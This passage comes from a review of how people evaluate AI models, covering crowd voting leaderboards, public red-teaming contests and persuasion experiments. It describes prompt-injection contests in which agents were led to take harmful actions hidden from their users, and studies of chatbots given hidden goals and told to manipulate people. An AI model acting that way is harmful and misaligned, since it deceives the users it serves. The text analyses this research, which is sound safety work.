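To check the quality of the votes, the founders asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 randomly chosen comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. Both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo, but the voters did so less often. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81% of the public's votes, compared with 87% and 89% of the votes from the two students. Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement with voters mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual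 errors.

This is good evidence that most people voted with some care, but weak evidence that the public would agree, since the experts were graduate students and the questions they judged came from the same visitors.

### HUMAINE: the same task on a paid panel

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, ran a similar comparison with people whose age, ethnicity and politics they knew, using a method they call HUMAINE. The study covered 28 AI models and 23,404 Prolific members in the United States and Britain. Participants chose a topic, sent the same three or more messages to two unnamed models, and picked a winner overall and on four qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. The median session took about 15 minutes, and participants earned £9 an hour.

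The researchers recruited separately for 22 groups, or strata. Each group was defined by age, ethnicity or party support in one of the two countries, and one person could belong to several. They then extended the Bradley–Terry method to give each model an overall rating plus an adjustment for each group, and weighted the adjustments to match the census.

Rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If the order within a group were random, the average difference would be about nine places, so the age groups still largely agreed. But some models' ranks changed a lot with age. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth.

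Some of this movement must be due to chance, since each group provided only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably. But chance should affect the three kinds of group about equally, because they had similar numbers of comparisons. The larger shift for age is therefore probably real, which gives reason to doubt that a ranking from mostly young voters would hold for pensioners.

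All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to its panel, so the company benefits from the conclusion that volunteer platforms are unrepresentative. The data are public, so others can check the analysis. A more basic problem is that Prolific's members are self-selected too, and weighting them by age, ethnicity and politics doesn't correct for their experience with AI or online tasks. The study may understate differences between age groups if people over 55 who do paid tasks online resemble younger people more than others their age do.

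The setting also changed what people asked. An AI model classified only 2.4% of the conversations as mainly requests for technical help, and health was the most common subject, at 12.9%. Arena's share for programming was much higher, at 30%, although Jung and colleagues used different categories. Neither mix is necessarily typical of ordinary use. A programmer may go to Arena with a real bug to fix, while a Prolific member has to think of something to discuss for 15 minutes.

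Petrova and colleagues criticise Arena's sampling, but they compare their ranking only with HELM's, a set of automated tests on which their winner, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked 13th. So the study doesn't show how much a census-weighted panel would change Arena's ranking. Even a direct comparison would leave the reason for any difference unclear, because HUMAINE's conversations were also longer and covered different topics. Showing the same saved pairs of Arena answers to Arena's voters and to the panel would isolate the effect of who is judging.

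### compar:IA, a government platform

The French government runs a voting platform, compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Like Arena, it shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report that it had received more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French.

The platform requires no account and collects no information about users' age, job or education. This makes it easier to take part, but Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that it also prevents them from weighting the votes. They believe that people already interested in AI or digital tools are overrepresented, and that recruitment through schools and similar institutions reinforces this. A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. People are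 also reluctant to enter confidential work questions because the platform may publish any prompt, so the votes may be a poor guide to how models perform in a law office or a hospital.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, compared the platform's ranking with Arena's for the 49 models that appear on both. The rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. This corresponds to a typical difference of about nine places (a root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight), compared with 20 for two unrelated rankings. The two self-selected crowds, voting in different settings, therefore agreed on the broad order but often disagreed on a model's exact place.

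Language may not be the main reason. The correlation was no higher (0.78) when the researchers used Arena's ranking for French prompts, though only 40 models were available for that comparison.

The way analysts treat formatting can affect a ranking as much as the choice of platform does. Voters on compar:IA tended to prefer answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary. Adjusting for these and other features of presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The platform's live ranking adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 ranked first with that adjustment and 47th without it.

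The preference for bold text might come from voters who only skim the answers. In an analysis of formatting alone, a difference of one standard deviation in bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% when the user had asked a single question, but by 7% after a longer conversation. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Good models may also use formatting to make their answers clearer, in which case adjusting the rankings for formatting removes part of what makes those models good. The adjusted rankings did not match tests of ability any better than the raw ranking did.

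### Rising standards

Users' ratings of a chatbot may fall over time because the chatbot got worse, people are asking harder questions, more critical users arrived, or the same users became harder to please. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of "frozen" models, whose versions never changed. They measured how often voters chose "both are bad", which Arena offers as an alternative to picking a winner or a tie.

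Across the whole period, 17.1% of votes on frozen pairs were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose between 2023 and 2024 in all 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

Harder prompts don't seem to be the main reason for the rise. It was 1.63 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language and difficulty, and 1.30 points among easy English prompts. But the records contain no text, so the prompts may have changed in ways that the difficulty labels don't capture.

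The researchers followed individual voters to check whether the overall share of votes rejecting both answers had risen only because newer voters rejected both more often. If so, each voter's own rate would have stayed flat. But among voters seen over at least a month, the rate rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart.

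Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. The probability that a voter's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. Later newcomers may have already used better chatbots elsewhere, or the platform may have begun to attract more critical people. But a change in who visited can't explain why the regular voters became harsher.

The records identify voters by network address, which weakens the evidence about individual voters. Two colleagues in an office may share an address, and a person who votes at home and at work may have two. If a strict colleague starts voting from a shared address, one voter will seem to have become harsher. If a regular user's address changes, that person will look like a newcomer. Also, only 6% of voters were seen over at least a month, although they cast 29% of the votes.

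The rankings were steadier than these verdicts. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. In 2024, this share showed no trend over seven months, give or take about 2 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The share had fallen by several points in 2023, but that estimate rests on far fewer votes. The 2024 pattern fits the idea that standards rose, because a voter who expects more can be disappointed by both answers and still see which is better.

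Voters' rising standards can hide progress in the models. An average model on Arena in August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

Chen and colleagues propose a correction that uses frozen references, which are unchanged models that a platform keeps in its comparisons. The platform subtracts their trend from the other models' trends. For example, if "both are bad" votes rise by 10 points in six months on one chatbot's pairs and by 8 points on reference pairs that don't include it, only 2 points need an explanation specific to that chatbot. The researchers tested the correction on 18 frozen models. Before the correction, 17 of them appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards, the average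 was 0.19 points a month.

A satisfaction survey among a chatbot's users needs a similar reference, even if the same people answer every month. The correction removes anything that shifts all models' scores together, such as harder questions. It doesn't make the voters representative, so if they are enthusiasts, the corrected figure still describes only enthusiasts' opinions.

### Bad votes and private tests

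*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) divides poor votes into apathetic, arbitrary and adversarial (cast to promote a particular model). Random clicking, like inattention in an experiment, mostly shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order.

Strategic voting is more harmful because all the votes push in the same direction. If a model has won half of 3,000 votes, another 125 votes in its favour raise its share to 52% and its rating by about 14 points, which can be enough to overtake a close rival. A cheater has to work out which anonymous answer comes from the favoured model, for example by its style. Arena filters out conversations that name a model or its developer, but people can still recognise a model's style.

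Chiang and colleagues tested a way to detect odd voters by comparing their choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. The stricter version caught 13 of 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 ordinary users. The users it missed behaved normally some of the time, as a careful cheater would.

Developers can also affect the ranking by choosing which results become public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released Llama 4, and that developers could withhold all but their best result. If all 27 variants were equally good and received 1,000 votes each, the highest score would still be about 22 points too high on average, through luck alone.

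Arena replied that any developer could test several variants and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that this gain fades as new votes come in. Under its 2026 policy, the score of a model tested anonymously stays preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release.

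New votes correct for luck, but private testing also shows a developer which variant Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best models, which is true to the extent that a developer's customers resemble the voters. Otherwise, the developer may release a variant that suits the voters better than its customers.

Singh and colleagues also argue that access to Arena's data helps developers fit their models to the site. When they trained a model on more of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that the test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much real voters would have noticed. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that had complained to Arena about how rarely its model appeared, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the evidence about the 27 variants.

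### Which uses of the votes survive

The votes are most useful to people who resemble the voters and ask similar questions. A programmer choosing between two coding assistants can learn a lot from Arena's votes on programming prompts. A large lead is also fairly good evidence for other people, since self-selected crowds in different settings roughly agree on how models rank. But a gap of a few places is a poor reason to buy one model over another, because it can reverse when the voters' ages change or when the ranking treats bold text differently.

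Votes can also show whether new models are better than old ones, as long as some unchanged models remain in the comparison. The share of "both are bad" votes does not measure progress or public satisfaction. Claiming that the ranking shows what people in general prefer requires evidence about people who don't visit the site.

The votes are weak evidence about accuracy and safety for almost any group of users. Arena's early voters overlooked some factual errors that the graduate students caught. In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, but an ordinary chat about cooking or sport also gives a model few chances to give a dangerous answer.

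## Public red-teaming contests: what a self-chosen crowd finds and misses

Red-teaming contests create situations, rare in ordinary chats, in which an AI model might say something dangerous. Organisers set tasks, such as getting a model to invent a law or reveal a secret, and award points or money to people who succeed.

Unusual participants are an advantage when the aim is only to find weaknesses. But organisers also publish how often attacks succeeded, and when the participants are unusual, those figures can be a misleading measure of how safe a model is.

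### Tasks, points and prizes

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list the tasks, which included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong or spread false information about citizens' rights. People who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

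The format influences who joins and what they try. A hacker convention in Las Vegas draws people who enjoy hacking and can get there. About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened. SeedAI, one of the organisers, also flew in 220 students from 18 states, who made up about a tenth of the 2,244 participants.

Participants had less than two and a half minutes per task, so they had to choose which tasks to attempt. They held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number and 191 about the least popular task, showing that a model treats majority and minority groups inconsistently. The three most popular tasks took up 31% of all conversations. Difficulty and points may have contributed, but a hidden number is also a familiar target for hackers, and it is obvious when someone has found it. Inconsistent treatment takes longer to demonstrate, and a grader may disagree that it has been shown.

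Organisers can also use points to steer people. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to search four models for cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), a success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two, and one point if it took three, because the agency wanted short examples for building automated tests. There were also bonuses for covering at least four of five kinds of bias, for finding five examples of one kind, and for every ten unique finds.

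The results reflect these rules. A single prompt was enough in 86.1% of the successes. IMDA presents this as a sign that bias is easy to elicit, and it may well be, but participants also earned three times as much for a one-prompt success as for a three-prompt one. Each of the four main kinds of bias made up 19% to 26% of the successes. The models may be about equally prone to all four, or the teams may have spread their efforts to earn the bonus.

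### What the instructions change

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. It found 13 ways the instructions varied, including length, whether they gave examples and whether they defined harm.

The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises for people and had a language model rewrite each set for every combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker followed each version against five AI models, and another AI system judged about 20,800 responses.

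Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions gave examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The success rate was lower with medium-length instructions (14.9%) than with short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31).

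The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, so any other difference between the two groups could explain the gap. The attackers were also AI models, which follow instructions more literally than a person who has skimmed the rules and is competing for a prize. Feffer and colleagues don't treat the simulation as a substitute for research with people.

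Still, they point out that an exercise can't rule out harms its instructions didn't cover, which is also true of human contests. At DEF CON, the organisers' list of 21 tasks limited what the crowd could report.

### How a few people dominate the results

Some contests limit who can join. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise held in autumn 2024 as part of ARIA, a testing programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The exercise was open to US residents aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and TV guide reveal spoilers.

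The organisers then chose the team for their next event, at a security conference in October 2024, from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues write that these people still came from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, but the selection favoured speed and skill at three particular tasks, plus some luck. Someone who would notice a subtle harm but scored few points could not be chosen for the second event.

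Skill can vary widely within one contest. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a competition in which about a third of participants solved everything, while many solved very little. Among active players, 98% completed the introductory task and 34% completed the last one. These percentages exclude people who signed up but never started, so an average person would probably do worse.

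*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent dataset, from a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The targets were AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email or changing computer code. Participants controlled one piece of material that an agent would read, and tried to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this to its user. The contest covered 13 models and 41 scenarios, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants held 271,588 chats, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times.

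| Event | Participants | Time available | Successes | Successes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 convention visitors and invited students | 50 minutes | 2,702 | 1.2 |
| NIST ARIA, 2024 | 457 US adults enrolled | September to October | Not given | Not given |
| Singapore in person, 2024 | 54 invited experts | Half a day | 1,335 | 25 |
| Singapore online, 2024 | 308 online participants | 12 days | 1,887 | 6 |
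| Gray Swan, published 2026 | 464 contestants | 3 weeks | 8,648 | 19 |

At DEF CON, the three winners had 58 accepted submissions between them, or 2% of the total. Graders accepted 81% of the winners' submissions, compared with 42% of all submissions. The winners were clearly better than most participants, but the short session gave them little chance to get many submissions accepted.

In the Gray Swan contest, which had no such time limit, the 50 most active people (11% of participants) produced about 88% of the successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with 2.5 for everyone else.

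Dziemian and colleagues attribute this concentration to a small number of skilled participants. But the top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the chats. If the same people had the most successes and the most chats, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and differed mainly in making 60 times as many attempts. The two groups may not match exactly, and the most active participants may have chosen harder targets, so skill could still have mattered a lot.

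The Singapore data show a similar pattern. The invited experts had four times as many successes per person as the online participants because they submitted four times as much. Reviewers accepted nearly the same share of both groups' submissions (60% and 61%). The experts had travelled to Singapore for the event, while online participants could log in whenever they liked.

The Gray Swan researchers looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and found five families of them. Four of the families each came entirely from one person, a different person for each family. These included the largest family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without those four people, the contest might have missed most of its widely applicable attacks, unless someone else had found them.

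### Motives and psychological costs

Prize money is unlikely to be the only motive, since the $40,000 in the Gray Swan contest works out at about 15 cents per attempt. Rankings, curiosity and the pleasure of beating a machine may do more to keep people taking part.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, interviewed people with a more personal reason to take part. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on as less able. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express prejudice against that group, and received $38 for a session of two hours or more.

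Many had joined to learn about AI's hidden dangers, just as visitors to volunteer websites come to learn. Others valued a rare chance to talk openly about discrimination, or hoped their work would make AI fairer. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Participants drew on personal experience to build their attacks. One, who worked as a private tutor, invented a scene in which a parent talks about a tutor from a regional university.

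This work raised participants' distress by about 1.1 SD and their negative feelings by 1.0 SD, where the SD measures how much the change varied from person to person. Participants also became more conscious of stigma (0.7 SD) and thought less well of their group (0.5 SD), though their personal self-esteem didn't change detectably. Five people had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to suggest follow-up support. One participant said, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry."

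The study had no comparison group, so part of the increase in negative feelings could come from doing any hard task for 45 minutes. That explanation is less convincing for the greater awareness of stigma. The researchers measured these effects straight after the task, so the results don't show how long they lasted.

Selection affects these estimates too. The announcement warned of offensive content, and the researchers excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma. An open contest without such screening could do more harm. But applicants also had to describe past discomfort about the stereotype, so people from regional universities who had never minded it might find the task easier.

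Kim and colleagues argue that people who have experienced a stereotype can ask questions that outsiders wouldn't think of. The tutor's scenario makes this plausible, but no outsiders did the same task, so the study can't show how much insiders add. If they add a lot, the people best able to find a harm in an open contest may also have the strongest reason to stay away from it.

### The chance that a crowd finds a flaw

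When one success is enough, the quantity of interest in a search is the chance that at least one person finds the flaw. Meng's formula doesn't apply because it gives the error of an average.

Suppose person i would find it with probability pᵢ, and would therefore miss it with probability 1 − pᵢ. If people search independently, the chance that they all miss it is the product of their individual chances of missing it. So

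chance that the crowd finds the flaw = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying over everyone who takes part.

If an expert has a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw and each novice has a 0.5% chance, a hundred novices together have a 39% chance of finding it (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). It would take 139 novices to match the expert. Adding the expert to the hundred novices raises the chance to 70%.

Self-selection is useful because it can attract experts. Suppose a population of 10,000 people contains 20 experts and the rest are novices. A random sample of 100 people has an 82% chance of containing no experts, and finds a given flaw only 45% of the time. If a contest also gets 100 people, but 10 are experts because experts like contests, it will find the same flaw more than 99.9% of the time.

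The same self-selection inflates the success rate. On average, 5.5% of contestants find the flaw, compared with 0.6% of the population, so using the contest's rate to estimate the share of people who can break the model would give a figure about nine times too high. The organisers have no reason to correct this by admitting fewer experts.

The formula assumes that people search independently, but contestants read the same guides, share tips and copy what works. In the Gray Swan contest, people could adapt a successful attack on one model to another. Copying produces more successes but fewer new ideas, so a hundred people using the same popular method may search little more widely than one person. IMDA's bonus for unique finds was a sensible way to discourage copying.

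People can also share a blind spot. If a flaw appears only in Tamil and nobody in the crowd knows Tamil, every pᵢ is close to zero, and doubling the crowd with similar people will barely help. One Tamil speaker with no technical training may be more likely to find the flaw than a thousand skilled hackers who don't know the language.

### What an attack success rate measures

In the Gray Swan contest, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) was 3.2% overall. It ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

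The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues counted every chat, including those that people abandoned without asking for a verdict, and found an overall rate of about 3%. Counting only submissions would have raised it to 12.8%. In the Korean study, 52 of 82 attempts (63%) succeeded, but an attempt was a whole conversation and participants decided for themselves whether it had worked. The gap between 3% and 63% is therefore almost no evidence of which models were safer.

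Neither figure applies to ordinary users, who aren't trying to break anything. How often their conversations go wrong depends on what they ask, and no contest samples that. A contest can still find problems that ordinary users might run into. The official report on the DEF CON event, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), concluded that the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from normal use. People who describe their preferences may accidentally lead a model to tell them what they want to hear, but the contest can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

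Singapore's IMDA told its experts to behave like ordinary users, to get closer to normal use. It concluded that cultural bias is "not uncommon in everyday use". The examples show that innocent-looking questions can produce biased answers. But the experts knew which stereotypes to look for and earned points for finding them, and some of their questions forced the model to choose between two groups. To estimate how common the problem is, IMDA would need a sample of questions that people ask outside a contest. The agency describes its findings as indicative.

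The success rate per attempt can instead understate the risk from a determined attacker, who doesn't stop after one failure. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of getting through in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts could therefore still be easy to break for someone with a weekend to spend on it.

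However, attempts aren't really independent. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and people had spread their attempts evenly, about 30 scenarios would have seen at least one success. Only 13 did. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so the 0.5% average overstates the risk in some scenarios and understates it in others.

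Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are when an attacker has a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off extra safety filters. A real attacker would usually have less information and face more defences. But a well-funded group could work for months, use several turns, automate its attempts and hire the best contestants. The prize fund came to less than $5 per success, and a criminal or a government could spend far more.

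Comparisons between models are more informative than the rates themselves. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, each person saw the models in an effectively random order, and most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. This design is good protection against people targeting well-known models. The design also matters because Anthropic proposed the competition and employs some of the paper's authors.

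Even so, people chose how much effort to put into each model. The researchers therefore ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest by a wide margin, but in this test 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. These percentages compare the models on the same attacks, but they aren't real-world rates either, because every attack had already worked at least once.

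Comparisons between contests are riskier. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4%, from an earlier contest with the UK AI Security Institute. The models, tasks and rules all differed from those of the later contest, so its 3.2% rate does not show that security had barely improved. The DEF CON total is even harder to interpret because some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with additional layers of protection.

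### When nobody finds anything

How much a failed search shows depends on who searched. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw, and a hundred novices from the earlier example look for it and fail. They would miss the flaw 61% of the time if it existed, so the chance that it exists falls to 0.61/(0.61 + 1), or 38%.

The crowd with ten experts would reduce the chance to less than 0.1%. This is much better evidence, but only for flaws that those experts would look for and recognise. In practice, nobody knows the values of pᵢ for an undiscovered flaw, so the organisers can't tell which of these two situations they are in.

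In 24 scenarios, every attack on Claude Opus 4.5 failed. At the usual 95% confidence level, 324 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 0.9% per attempt. An attacker with a 0.9% chance per attempt would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The 0.9% limit applies to future attackers only if they are no better than the contestants.

Organisers could learn more from a failed search by planting known flaws of different kinds in a test model. If the crowd found 18 of 20 flaws planted in English and 3 of 20 planted in Thai, its failure to find any others would be fairly reassuring for English but not for Thai. Organisers could use these rates to estimate the chance in the formula directly, provided the planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones.

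### Do open events widen coverage?

Organisers of public contests argue mainly that developers' own teams are too small, and their members too similar, to think of everything. In ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and helped to organise the DEF CON event, argues that public exercises bring in more diverse perspectives than a typical professional team. Kennedy and colleagues add that in-house teams tend to rely on the developer's own list of harms and may overlook those that users would name.

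Singapore provides the best support for this argument. Before the event, IMDA asked its experts which biases mattered most in their countries, starting from the categories of an American test. The Indian participants put caste first, which was not one of those categories. The Vietnamese participants said that prejudice in their country tends to favour older people, whereas Western tests would look for prejudice against them. A larger team of American engineers could easily have missed both biases.

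But these insights came from workshops held before the contest, with people the organisers had chosen for their knowledge. Opening a contest to anyone doesn't have the same effect. At DEF CON, one of the 21 tasks was to find harmful behaviour in a language other than English, and it attracted only 2.4% of the conversations. In Singapore, where every participant worked in both English and a regional language, the regional languages accounted for 69% of successes. This shows that organisers can get people to test languages that a convention crowd mostly ignored. It doesn't prove that safeguards are weaker in those languages, since the participants' language skills influenced the figure, as IMDA acknowledges.

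IMDA staff told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*) that safeguards that look robust in English can fail unnoticed when users switch languages or use local slang. For its second challenge, the agency recruited more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries and shifted the focus from stereotypes to leaks of private data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

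Critics also doubt that contests test the right things. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asks whether companies mostly test their models by typing prompts or also consider other ways to attack an AI system. A contest in a chat window can't reveal, for example, that an employee's password is easy to steal. It also asks how companies make sure that red-teaming prevents harm. Finding successful attacks doesn't protect anyone until developers fix the weaknesses behind them.

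The DEF CON organisers changed their format in 2024, which partly addressed the problem of a fixed task list. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, written by the winner of that year's prize for the best single submission, explains that participants had to find flaws that the model's documentation didn't already mention. This rewards new discoveries over known tricks. Participants also have to read the documentation and argue that the flaw matters, which probably makes the crowd smaller and more expert. That could be worthwhile for finding new flaws, but it takes the event further from the general public, whose perspectives the organisers wanted to include.

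## Persuasion experiments: paid conversations compared with ordinary use

Persuasion experiments test whether talking with a model changes what people think. Most participants belong to paid panels, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than other people. The researchers also pick the topic and pay participants to discuss it, so most of them have a conversation they would not have started themselves. This is a separate problem from the selection of people, because it would affect the results even if researchers drew participants at random from the whole population.

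### A paid conversation, step by step

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 British adults from Prolific. Participants first had to pass a writing test, then read statements about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The software randomly assigned them to a persuasive chat with an AI model or to a control group without one. The model was instructed to argue for a set position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or giving facts. After two to ten turns, participants rated the statements again.

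The average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points, compared with 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. They had further to move, so a sample with many opponents will show a larger average effect than one full of supporters, even if nobody in it is unusually easy to persuade.

Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and at least a third of the chat's effect remained a month later. The most effective strategy was to give a lot of facts and evidence.

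Participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that many found the discussion engaging. However, they had already joined a panel, accepted a study and started talking. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up such demanding political discussions outside a survey, and they call this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice.

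### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a similar procedure to compare AI models with people. AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than 132 ordinary Prolific members, 5.6 points more than 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters and 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers.

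The people being persuaded also came from Prolific, and many took part more than once. In the three experiments on political attitudes, 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations, about four each. AI's lead over humans also held in people's first sessions. AI and human persuaders talked to people from the same pool, so who took part affects AI's lead less than it affects the size of AI's effect.

Paying participants to read the messages could still affect the comparison between AI models and human debaters. The models wrote 294 words per message on average, and the debaters wrote 54. When a model had to write at human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. AI's advantage therefore seems to depend on people reading long messages full of claims, which they have more reason to do when they are paid than in ordinary use.

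Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. This is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but politeness could still explain some of the other 11. They also acknowledge that people who wouldn't opt into such conversations may respond differently.

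### Three countries and three subjects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky investment fund. For others, the chatbot was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

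The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side the chatbot or cards promoted.

| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, the manipulative chatbot raised the odds of switching by a factor of 3.4 in finance, 2.1 in public policy and 1.4 in health. This ordering depends partly on the cards, because the health cards looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option, 59% became much more convinced after the manipulative health chat and 58% after the health cards. In finance, the figures were 49% after the chat and 17% after the cards, so the chat's advantage over the cards was much larger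 there.

Outcomes also differed between countries in every subject, and the differences were largest between India and the other two countries. In the health and policy studies, for example, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action, such as signing a petition, but less likely to become more convinced. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not hold in another.

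This is plausible, but the country tests are weaker evidence for it than they seem. They combined people who had talked with the chatbot and people who had only read cards. If 60% of participants in India and 40% in Britain signed a petition, with or without the chatbot, the test would find a clear difference between the countries even though the chatbot had no effect. The ways crowd workers differ from the general population may also vary between India and Britain, and the researchers adapted the policies and investment funds to each country.

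### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. A survey experiment makes sure that people receive the message and measures only how many accept it. For a whole population,

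number persuaded = number who receive the message × share of them whom it persuades

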